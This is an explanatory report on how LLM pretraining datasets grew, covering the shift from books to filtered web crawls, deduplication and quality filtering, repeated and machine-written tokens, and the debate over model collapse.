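Overtraining contributed less to the growth of datasets than it appears to from small models alone. A developer that has assembled 15 or 30 trillion tokens for a flagship can train a small model on the same text without collecting more, so flagships are better evidence of why datasets grew. For Llama 3.1 405B, nearly all the increase in tokens came from greater training compute.

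For V4-Pro, the higher ratio of tokens to active parameters contributed more than compute did, but part of the ratio's rise reflects the higher optimum for mixture-of-experts models. If that optimum is 48 to 130 tokens per active parameter, overtraining multiplied the token count by 2.3 to 3.7, which is a quarter to two fifths of the 24-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. DeepSeek's more recent growth splits similarly. The token count rose 2.2-fold between V3 and V4-Pro, with compute contributing a factor of 1.7 and the higher ratio a factor of 1.3. The same calculation is impossible for the leading closed models because their developers publish neither parameter counts nor exact token counts.

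## How the mix of sources changed as datasets grew

OpenAI trained GPT-1 only on books, but by 2023 Meta was taking more than four fifths of LLaMA's text from web crawls. Developers turned to the web because they needed trillions of tokens, and Wikipedia and the available book collections hold only billions. Many crawled pages are spam, duplicates or text in unwanted languages. Developers typically discard about 90 to 99 percent of all crawled pages, so the size of a web dataset depends largely on how strict its filters are. More recently, code, mathematics and long documents have made up a larger share of the training text.

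### From books to web crawls

GPT-1 was trained on about a billion words from BookCorpus, which *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes as a collection of more than 11,000 books. For GPT-2, OpenAI used web pages chosen by people, collecting those that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. Kaplan and colleagues added the links from January to October 2018, which brought the collection to 20.3 million documents. It still had only about 23 billion tokens because it could grow no faster than Reddit users posted links.

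GPT-3 needed 300 billion tokens, so OpenAI added text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates from 2007. The report on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists how much text OpenAI had from each source and how heavily it used it:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
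| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% |

OpenAI considered most Common Crawl text worse than the other sources. It kept only pages that resembled its reference collections, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. It then gave most of the smaller sources more weight than their size warranted, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

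Other researchers gave selected sources even more weight. The Pile, an open dataset whose size *Beyond Scale* (2023) puts at 825 GiB, combines 22 smaller datasets, including medical abstracts, GitHub code and arXiv papers. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced it, explains that books were included to help a model follow long passages, and arXiv papers to teach it the typesetting language LaTeX. The dataset's main book collection, Books3, contains around 200,000 books from pirate sources, most of them still in copyright according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023). DeepMind also relied heavily on books. It compared seven mixtures of sources for its Gopher model and chose one in which books supply more than a quarter of the text, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021).

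With LLaMA, the mix shifted back toward web text, partly because Meta used only public data. Meta had 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, whereas DeepMind and Google had up to 2 terabytes of books. Touvron and colleagues suggested this difference as a reason why LLaMA-65B scored a few points below Chinchilla and PaLM on MMLU's exam questions.

The table below shows how much of the text came from broad web crawls, not counting pages that people had selected by linking to them. The figures for GPT-3, The Pile and PaLM are from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023). Those for the last three models are from *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

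| Year | Model or dataset | Tokens | Share from broad web crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | about 1 billion | none |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | about 11 billion | none |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 300 billion | 60% |
| 2021 | The Pile | about 340 billion | 18% |
| 2021 | Gopher | 300 billion | about 57% |
| 2022 | PaLM | 780 billion | 27% |
| 2023 | LLaMA-65B | 1.4 trillion | 82% |
| 2023 | Falcon | 3.5 trillion | 84% |
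| 2024 | OLMo 2 | 3.9 trillion | over 95% |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 76% |

### Why Wikipedia and books lost their share

If a source holds S tokens and makes up a fraction w of a training run of D tokens, the run has to go through it

$$\frac{wD}{S}$$

times. English Wikipedia, together with the much smaller Wikibooks, holds 3.7 billion tokens in OLMo 2's dataset. Books3 holds 25.7 billion and supplied 14.3 percent of the text for Megatron-Turing NLG, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). The table shows how often later runs would have had to repeat each source to keep Wikipedia at GPT-3's 3 percent and Books3 at 14.3 percent.

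| Model | Tokens seen | Passes over Wikipedia | Passes over Books3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 270 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 1.4 trillion | 11 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 122 | 83 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 292 | 200 |

Repeated text helps less and less after about four passes, so neither Wikipedia nor books could keep its share in a run the size of Llama 3's. Even the 20 language editions of Wikipedia in LLaMA's dataset come to only about 25 billion tokens, and keeping them at LLaMA's 4.5 percent would have taken 27 passes. To keep the share of books without repeating any, Meta would have needed 2.1 trillion tokens, or about 17 million books of the average length in Books3.

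Common Crawl could supply enough text for datasets of trillions of tokens. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from all of its crawls before 2023 for *DataComp-LM*, 16 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Wikipedia's share has fallen to almost nothing. In Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent of the pretraining text.

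### Models trained on web text alone

In the RefinedWeb study, Penedo and colleagues trained models on web text alone, which many researchers expected to give worse results. They built a dataset of 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and excluded Wikipedia, arXiv and other well-known sources. They then trained models of 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The average scores on six tasks were 59.8 percent for RefinedWeb, 59.6 percent for C4 (an older filtered crawl) and 57.9 percent for The Pile. Larger models trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb matched GPT-3 models of similar size.

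To measure what the selected sources added, Li and colleagues then trained models of 1.4 billion parameters either on web text alone or on a mixture in which one third of the text came from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub, as in LLaMA. The mixture raised the average score on 22 tasks from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text was C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text was DCLM-Baseline, their own more strictly filtered dataset. Much of the benefit of selected sources had therefore probably come from making up for poor web text.

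But these tests mostly measure English comprehension and general knowledge. Li and colleagues found their models weaker at code and mathematics, so they added datasets of both for their largest run. The Falcon developers, who had argued for using web text alone, also took 16 percent of their final mixture from selected sources.

### What a filtering pipeline removes

Turning a crawl into a training dataset takes several steps, and each one removes a large part of what is left. The table gives the share of the original pages that remains after each step in two pipelines. (RefinedWeb's figures switch from pages to tokens after language detection.)

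| After this step | RefinedWeb | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction and language detection | 48% | not given |
| Rules against spam and junk | 23% | 15% |
| Removal of duplicates | about 12% | 3.8% |
| Selection by quality and topic | not used | 1.2% |

The Olmo 3 pipeline started with 252.6 billion pages from 104 crawls and supplied 3.15 billion to the final mixture.

Text extraction turns a page's HTML code into plain text without menus, advertisements and cookie notices. Common Crawl's ready-made text version keeps much of this clutter. In Li and colleagues' experiments, replacing that version with the output of a better program raised the score from 20.7 to at least 24.1. The choice of program also affects the token count. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared two programs on 13 crawls, with the same language detection and duplicate removal, and got 994 billion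 tokens from one and 1.38 trillion from the other.

Language detection uses a small classifier that recognises languages by their letter sequences. Keeping only English removes about half of the pages, including many that a developer of a multilingual model would keep. Simple rules then remove pages that are very short, full of symbols or highly repetitive. One rule, from C4, drops every line without closing punctuation, which would have removed about 30 percent of the tokens in FineWeb, a web dataset from the company Hugging Face. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, replaced it with a milder rule that removed 10 percent.

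Duplicates are the largest remaining group. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, two thirds of the pages that passed the rules were exact copies of others. Near-copies are harder to find, because comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long. The usual method, MinHash, reduces each page to a short list of numbers computed from its five-word sequences. The chance that two pages agree on any one number is s, the fraction of their combined sequences that appear in both. FineWeb's developers computed 112 numbers for each page, in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if every number in at least one group matched. The probability of this is

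$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

It is 5 percent for pages that share half of their sequences, 77 percent for pages that share three quarters, and over 99.9 percent for pages that share nine tenths.

The way duplicates are removed can greatly change a dataset's size, and removing more of them does not always make the dataset better. When FineWeb's developers removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest, the dataset shrank from 36 to 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on it hardly improved. The oldest crawls lost up to 90 percent of their text. In one crawl from 2013, the text that remained was worse than the text that was removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably tend to stay online and turn up again in later crawls, so removing every page with a later copy leaves mostly junk. The developers instead removed duplicates only within each crawl,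 which left 20 trillion tokens, and further rules cut this to the published 15 trillion.

The last step is to filter pages with a quality classifier. To build one for FineWeb, the developers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and ran it over the whole dataset, which took 6,000 processor-hours. They kept the pages rated 3 or higher, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9 percent of the dataset, and published them as FineWeb-Edu. In a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, this filtering raised the average MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent.

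Li and colleagues used a simpler classifier based on words and word pairs, and kept the top 10 percent of pages. On these tests, Wikipedia articles were not the best examples of good text to give the classifier. Models trained on the pages it selected scored 35.7 with Wikipedia articles as the examples, and 41.0 with instructions and their answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

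### A small clean dataset or a large rough one

A strict filter raises the average quality of pages but leaves fewer of them. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that lowering FineWeb-Edu's minimum rating from 3 to 2 increases the total from 1.3 to 5.4 trillion tokens. The stricter filter leaves enough text for a short training run, but a longer run would have to repeat that text many times.

NVIDIA built the Nemotron-CC dataset to keep more good text. Su and colleagues combined three quality classifiers because each missed many pages that another rated highly. They also exempted high-scoring pages from the usual filtering rules, which they had found removed 18 percent of the high-quality tokens. To compare the result with earlier datasets, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with 73 percent of the tokens drawn from the dataset being tested.

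| Dataset | Distinct tokens | Passes in a 15-trillion-token run | MMLU score after 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 75 | 42.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 trillion | 15 | 53.4 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 1.1 trillion | 14 | 59.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 6.3 trillion | 2.4 | 53.0 |

The distinct counts leave out near-duplicates but include machine-written text in both versions of Nemotron-CC. The number of passes is calculated on the assumption that the whole run uses one dataset.

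For training on a trillion tokens, the small clean part of Nemotron-CC was clearly the best choice. Su and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on the same number of tokens, but its average lead across ten tests was only half a point. Su and colleagues did not train a model for 15 trillion tokens on a smaller, cleaner dataset, so their case for using a larger dataset in long runs rests mainly on earlier evidence that repeating data many times gives diminishing returns.

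*Olmo 3* describes a compromise in which its developers divided the web text into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one example, the training run uses the top 5 percent of a topic seven times and leaves out the bottom 40 percent. In their tests, this worked better than using every page above a cut-off once. They capped repeats at seven after experiments, so a longer run would have to include lower-quality pages.

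### Code, mathematics, languages and long documents

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the most detailed account of a large commercial mixture. About 50 percent of the tokens in that mixture are general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. GitHub code made up 4.5 percent of the mixture for the first LLaMA. Between the two models, code grew 42-fold, from about 63 billion tokens to 2.7 trillion, while the total grew 11-fold.

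Meta classified LLaMA's text by origin and Llama 3's by content, so the two mixtures are not fully comparable. Some of Llama 3's code and mathematics came from ordinary web pages, which Meta found with classifiers trained on ratings generated by Llama 2. Meta reduced the share of text on topics that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. To choose the proportions, it trained several small models on each candidate mixture, used the results to predict how a large model trained on that mixture would perform, and tested the best candidate on a larger model.

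Developers of closed models do not publish the share of training data that came from each source. A model's tokenizer provides some evidence, since its vocabulary reflects which strings were frequent in the sample used to build it, but this evidence can mislead. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates 23 percent books and 11 percent web text from LLaMA's tokenizer, while Meta trained the model on 4.5 percent books and 82 percent web text. Meta probably built the tokenizer from a different sample.

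DeepSeek built the dataset for its 2026 models, more than 32 trillion tokens, starting from the DeepSeek-V3 dataset. *DeepSeek-V4* describes mathematics and code as core components and reports a larger multilingual collection, meant to capture less common knowledge from different cultures. DeepSeek also filtered out web pages that programs had generated in bulk from templates. The report gives no percentages, so it shows which kinds of text DeepSeek considered important but not how much of the growth since V3 came from each.

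DeepSeek emphasized long documents, such as scientific papers and technical reports. During training it gradually lengthened the passages the model reads at once from about 4,000 tokens to a million, and few web pages are long enough to be useful for that. In the Olmo 3 collection, the average web page has about 840 tokens and the average academic PDF about 9,600. A book in Books3 has roughly 130,000 tokens.

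PDFs are also a large source of text, but most earlier open datasets barely used them because their text is difficult to extract. A PDF file records where each piece of text goes on the page, which is often not enough to recover the reading order. *olmOCR* (2025) describes a model that instead extracts text from images of the pages, and a collection of more than 240 million PDFs from public websites to process with it. Olmo 3's developers reduced a collection of about this size to 108 million documents by removing duplicates, spam, private information and non-English text. The PDFs supplied 13.6 percent of the final mixture, which is the main reason its share of web pages is lower than OLMo 2's.

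Code and mathematics are scarcer. The Olmo 3 run used its 137 billion tokens of code three times and its 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages more than four times. Even so, code made up only 6.9 percent of the mixture and mathematical web pages 2.6 percent, far below the shares in Llama 3.

### Saving the best text for last

A few billion tokens of excellent text would have little influence if scattered through a training run of many trillions. Many developers therefore save such text for a short final stage, when they lower the learning rate. NVIDIA, for example, saved 5 trillion higher-quality tokens for this stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training. In the middle stage of training, DeepSeek added examples of models using software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

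In the Olmo 3 recipe, this stage has 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pretraining total, and its mixture is very different. Web pages fall to 27 percent, while code rises to 20 percent and mathematics to 19 percent. Much of the rest is question-answer pairs, instructions and worked reasoning, mostly machine-written.

Developers can also use the final stage to test new text with little compute. The Olmo 3 developers typically mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate source with 5 billion tokens of web text and continued training an existing model on the mixture. They ran 80 such tests for mathematics alone. In one, training on 1.1 billion tokens of new problems and solutions, mixed with the same amount of web text, raised the score on the MATH benchmark by 13 points. However, the developers had generated these problems from the benchmark's training questions, so some of the gain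 may come from familiarity with that style of problem rather than better mathematics in general.

Meta's results suggest that ending training with questions from a benchmark's training set helps larger models less. When Meta did this for Llama 3 8B with two mathematics benchmarks, scores on separate questions from those benchmarks rose by 24 percent and 6.4 percent. The improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model, and Meta concluded that the larger model did not need such specific examples.

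### Better data compared with better models

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel's group published an experiment that compared progress in data with progress in model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the group chose a public dataset and a published training recipe, which covers the model's architecture and how its parameters are updated. The datasets range from OpenWebText, an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, to the heavily filtered Ultra-FineWeb, and the recipes from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's.

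The group trained models on combinations of datasets and recipes at five levels of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination, it used the loss on unseen text from the same dataset to look for the best split between parameters and tokens. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so it compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. It then calculated how much less compute a newer dataset or recipe needed to match the score of the 2019 one.

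At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and improvements in recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The annual gains were about 1.5 times for data and 1.24 times for recipes. In a grid of all 49 combinations of dataset and recipe at a third of that compute, adding one effect for the dataset and one for the recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so most improvements in data did not depend on a particular recipe. However, the gains overlapped when measured as compute. Together, the 2025 dataset and recipe were equivalent to about 15 times the compute, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

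The largest runs in the experiment used about a millionth of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the group gave several reasons why the result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk text harms it more. Many changes in model design were meant to make large runs possible, by keeping training stable or reducing memory use, and would bring little benefit in a small one. The tests also favour datasets of ordinary English prose. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its code, patents and medical abstracts help little with the test questions.

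The experiment also measured only the quality of the text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a compute-optimal run under the Chinchilla rule uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText. None of the datasets was too small, so the growth from billions to trillions of tokens did not affect the result.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, using about 10,000 times the compute of Patel's largest runs. The model came within three points of Llama 3 8B on MMLU with less than a sixth of the compute, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to better filtering. Meta saw a negligible gain from carefully chosen text at 405 billion parameters, which suggests that such text matters less for the largest models, although Meta tested only a small amount of mathematics at the end of training. Dataset size also matters for long runs, since a run as long as Li and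 colleagues' would need nearly 300 passes over OpenWebText.

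## Repeated and machine-written text in the token count

A training run of 30 trillion tokens may contain 30 trillion tokens of distinct human writing or less than a tenth of that. Developers make up the difference by training on the same text several times and by having models write or rewrite text. Training on the same dataset up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text, but further passes help less and less. In several recent models, 40 to 55 percent of the training tokens were machine-written. In theory and in experiments far smaller than the largest training runs, machine-written text harms later models most when it replaces human text instead of adding to it.

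### Three kinds of token

The tokens in a training run come from three kinds of text: human text used for the first time, repeated human text, and synthetic text, which a model wrote or rewrote. The table shows four made-up runs of 30 trillion tokens, assuming that each synthetic token appears only once.

| Run | Human text, first pass | Human text, repeats | Synthetic text | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
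| A | 30 trillion | 0 | 0 | 30 trillion |
| B | 7.5 trillion | 22.5 trillion | 0 | 7.5 trillion |
| C | 9 trillion | 9 trillion | 12 trillion | 21 trillion |
| D | 2.5 trillion | 10 trillion | 17.5 trillion | 20 trillion |

All four developers could truthfully report 30 trillion tokens. If they also published the dataset size, readers could tell A from B but not C from D, even though C contains 3.6 times as much human writing as D.

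According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), 40 percent of the training tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4 came from 290 billion tokens of synthetic text, which the model saw 13.8 times. Another 15 percent came from 290 billion tokens of rewritten web pages, seen 5.2 times. These figures imply a run of about 10 trillion tokens, of which 5.5 trillion came from 580 billion distinct synthetic tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also describes a mixture that repeats synthetic text, along with the best web pages, for several epochs and leaves out large pools of medium-quality pages. The paper's published token totals include the repeats.

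### How much a repeated token is worth

The standard study of repetition is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of filtered web text. In one comparison, they trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for one pass over 178 billion tokens and another of the same size for four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

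However, a small difference in loss can correspond to a lot of text, because the loss falls slowly at the end of a long run. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's experiments, a 0.5 percent higher loss in a model of this size is equivalent to training on about a sixth fewer tokens.

To describe the decline in value, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data D′. For U distinct tokens repeated R times after the first pass,

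$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

The constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose value. When R is much smaller than R\*, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of U(1 + R\*).

Their experiments gave an R\* of about 15. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted the same formula to smaller models trained on 0.5 to 2.6 billion distinct tokens and got 4.4 for ordinary dense models. The two constants give similar results for a few passes and very different ones for many:

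| Passes over the text | Effective data if R\* = 15 | Effective data if R\* = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 1.0 × U |
| 2 | 2.0 × U | 1.9 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 3.2 × U |
| 8 | 6.6 × U | 4.5 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 5.3 × U |
| No limit | 16 × U | 5.4 × U |

Run B, with four passes over 7.5 trillion tokens, would therefore be worth 24 to 28 trillion fresh tokens, if either constant holds at that scale. Sixteen passes over the same text would process 120 trillion tokens and be worth 39 to 79 trillion fresh tokens.

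### When repetition raises the loss

In the effective-data formula, an extra pass over the data may not help, but it never increases the predicted loss. Real models can overfit, however, and Muennighoff and colleagues noticed that their formula greatly underestimated the loss of overfitted models, including some trained for 44 epochs.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token at full value but add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

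$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U}$$

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text increases. To test the formula, they gave each competing rule 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, then trained the model that it recommended. The effective-data formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

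Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly by checking how much fresh text would have given the same loss. Their models had 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after roughly

$$2.7 \times \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

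epochs. That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. In the effective-data formula, the same point comes at about 25 epochs if R\* is 15 and about 8 if it is 4.4, so the earlier and more optimistic constant probably overstates the value of heavy repetition.

Studies have also disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong traced this to whether each study fixed the amount of distinct text or increased it with model size. With a fixed amount, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.

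The order of training matters too. Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the dataset several times in a row instead of going through the whole dataset before starting again. The loss rose sharply, even though every token appeared equally often.

### Sparse models and repeated text

Mixture-of-experts models seem to overfit sooner than dense ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, with the same total number of tokens seen. Performance began to decline slightly at eight passes over the data for dense models and at four for mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts models performed better than the dense ones up to 16 passes but worse at 32.

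The damage depended on total parameters, not active ones. Jha and colleagues also found that the router's assignment of tokens to experts stabilises early in training. Each expert then trains on a small, nearly fixed part of the text, which makes that text easier to memorise.

The choice between counting active and total parameters matters for the large open-weight models, because their ratios differ so much between the two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 670 training tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter. Chai and Xiong's formula would put the half-value point at about 13 epochs using the first ratio and 6 using the second. Neither number is a reliable forecast, because they fitted the formula to models with at most 361 million parameters, but the second is safer to use if Jha and colleagues' result holds for large models.

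Jha and colleagues found that raising the training budget from 20 to 80 tokens per active parameter barely changed the effect of repetition, whereas Chai and Xiong found that longer runs tolerate more epochs. These findings may be compatible, because a fourfold increase in budget raises Chai and Xiong's threshold by only about 40 percent, which would be easy to miss in tests at 4, 8 and 16 passes.

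Wu and colleagues studied a different kind of sparsity, dynamic sparse training, in which many or most of a network's connections are set to zero and the set of active connections keeps changing. When half the connections were zero, R\* rose from 4.4 to about 6.9, so repeated text stayed useful for longer. Sparsity therefore isn't harmful in itself. The results may differ because dynamic sparse training keeps spreading updates over new parameters, while the updates to an expert keep going to the same ones.

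### Getting more from a fixed dataset

Stronger regularisation (changes to training that discourage memorising) makes repetition less harmful. The most common kind is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Developers usually set it to 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that a setting of 1.0 reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, but with about 30 times as much, larger models were consistently better. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. They estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to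 match the combined method.

That figure applies in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models, so no developer could achieve the whole gain. But a practical model may keep much of it. Kim and colleagues distilled eight 300-million-parameter models into one of the same size, which kept 83 percent of the improvement from averaging.

Hiding random tokens in the input while training the model to predict the next token gives a further gain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added this method to strong weight decay and estimated that it helped as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The method requires a second pass through the network for every batch.

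These methods use more compute to make up for having less text, which is attractive if compute keeps growing faster than the supply of writing. But the main experiments in both studies used 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, tens of thousands of times fewer than a frontier run. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that the savings persist with more text, but that prediction deserves little weight at 15 trillion tokens.

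### Rewriting text instead of repeating it

A developer can also have a model rewrite a document, so that training covers the same facts in different words. Moonshot did this for Kimi K2. According to *Kimi K2*, it instructed a language model to rewrite texts in various styles and from various perspectives. It split long documents into short passages, had the model rewrite them in order with the earlier text as context, and joined the results. It then compared each rewrite with its source to check that the meaning had not changed.

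Moonshot tested the method on an early version of the model, using encyclopedia text and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes over each version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Most of the gain in this test came from rewriting the text, not from the variety of versions. A single rewritten version, repeated ten times, gave 3.6 of the 5.2 points, perhaps because it stated the facts more clearly or in a form closer to the questions. The other 1.6 points came from variety, which may have helped by preventing memorising. For the final dataset, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice.

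Ten rewritten versions of an encyclopedia multiply the dataset size by ten without adding new facts, whereas training on the original ten times does not change the size. Programs that remove near-duplicates by comparing five-word sequences will mostly miss the rewritten versions.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested different proportions of rewritten and ordinary web text in more than 1,000 training runs. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached a given loss with 5 to 10 times less training than ordinary text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary text. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model produced better rewrites than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did not improve them further.

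The web text in this study was unfiltered, so part of the speed-up probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter could also do. A developer who starts from well-filtered text should expect a smaller gain.

### Synthetic shares of named models

Few developers publish the synthetic share of their training text, and some of the figures below have to be worked out from other numbers.

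| Model | Tokens seen | Synthetic share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | None added on purpose | Disclosed |
| Phi-4 | about 10 trillion | 55% | Disclosed |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | about 40% | Inferred from the dataset |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | at least 46% | Sum of disclosed categories |

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, including 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. The full mixture had 20 trillion tokens, from which Arcee drew 17 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into the mixture, it made up about 40 percent of it.

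In the charts in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, synthetic web text and synthetic question-and-answer text make up 47 percent of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 43 percent of the last 5 trillion, or about 9.3 trillion tokens. The full share of synthetic text could be higher, because the mathematics and code categories do not separate human from synthetic text.

At most 10.7 trillion of Nemotron 3 Ultra's tokens were therefore human-written, including any repeats. That is probably less human text than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, although Nemotron's total token count is a third higher. Disclosed totals have been roughly flat since 2024, but some newer datasets appear to contain less human writing than older ones.

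DeepSeek-V3's token count also includes machine-written text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that the V3 dataset consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any recent web crawl will include such text, and no developer can count it exactly.

### The dispute over model collapse

Model collapse is a decline in quality over successive generations of models, each trained on text generated by earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. A model's output is a limited sample of what it learned, so rare words and facts drop out by chance, and the next model can't learn them.

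Whether this happens depends heavily on what becomes of the older text. Suppose that a "model" only estimates an average. The first generation uses a batch of human data, and each later one generates a new batch of the same size centred on the current estimate. If the new batch replaces the old data, each generation adds a full new sampling error. If the new batch joins the old data, it makes up only 1/n of the total at generation n, so it moves the estimate by only 1/n as much. The expected squared error, in multiples of the first generation's, is then

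$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | New data replace old | New data join old | All batches human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that accumulating data avoids model collapse, whereas some earlier studies had concluded that it only delays collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the theory. The original human data must stay in the dataset, but their share can shrink towards zero.

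*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists in a mixture unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. This looks like the opposite result but is compatible with the earlier one, because the paper compares a mixture with the same amount of purely human data. In the example above, this is the comparison between the third column and the fourth, where 100 human batches would have cut the error to a hundredth. Accumulation stops the error from growing, but the synthetic batches do not reduce it. Much of the dispute is about which of the two results should be called "collapse", a confusion that *Position* (2025) tries to sort out.

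A developer who has run out of human text can repeat it or add synthetic text, so a comparison between synthetic text and an equal amount of human text is not relevant to that choice. Moonshot's small experiment suggests that adding synthetic text can work better than repetition. Rewriting also differs from the setting the theory describes, because every rewritten document starts from a human one and developers can discard bad versions.

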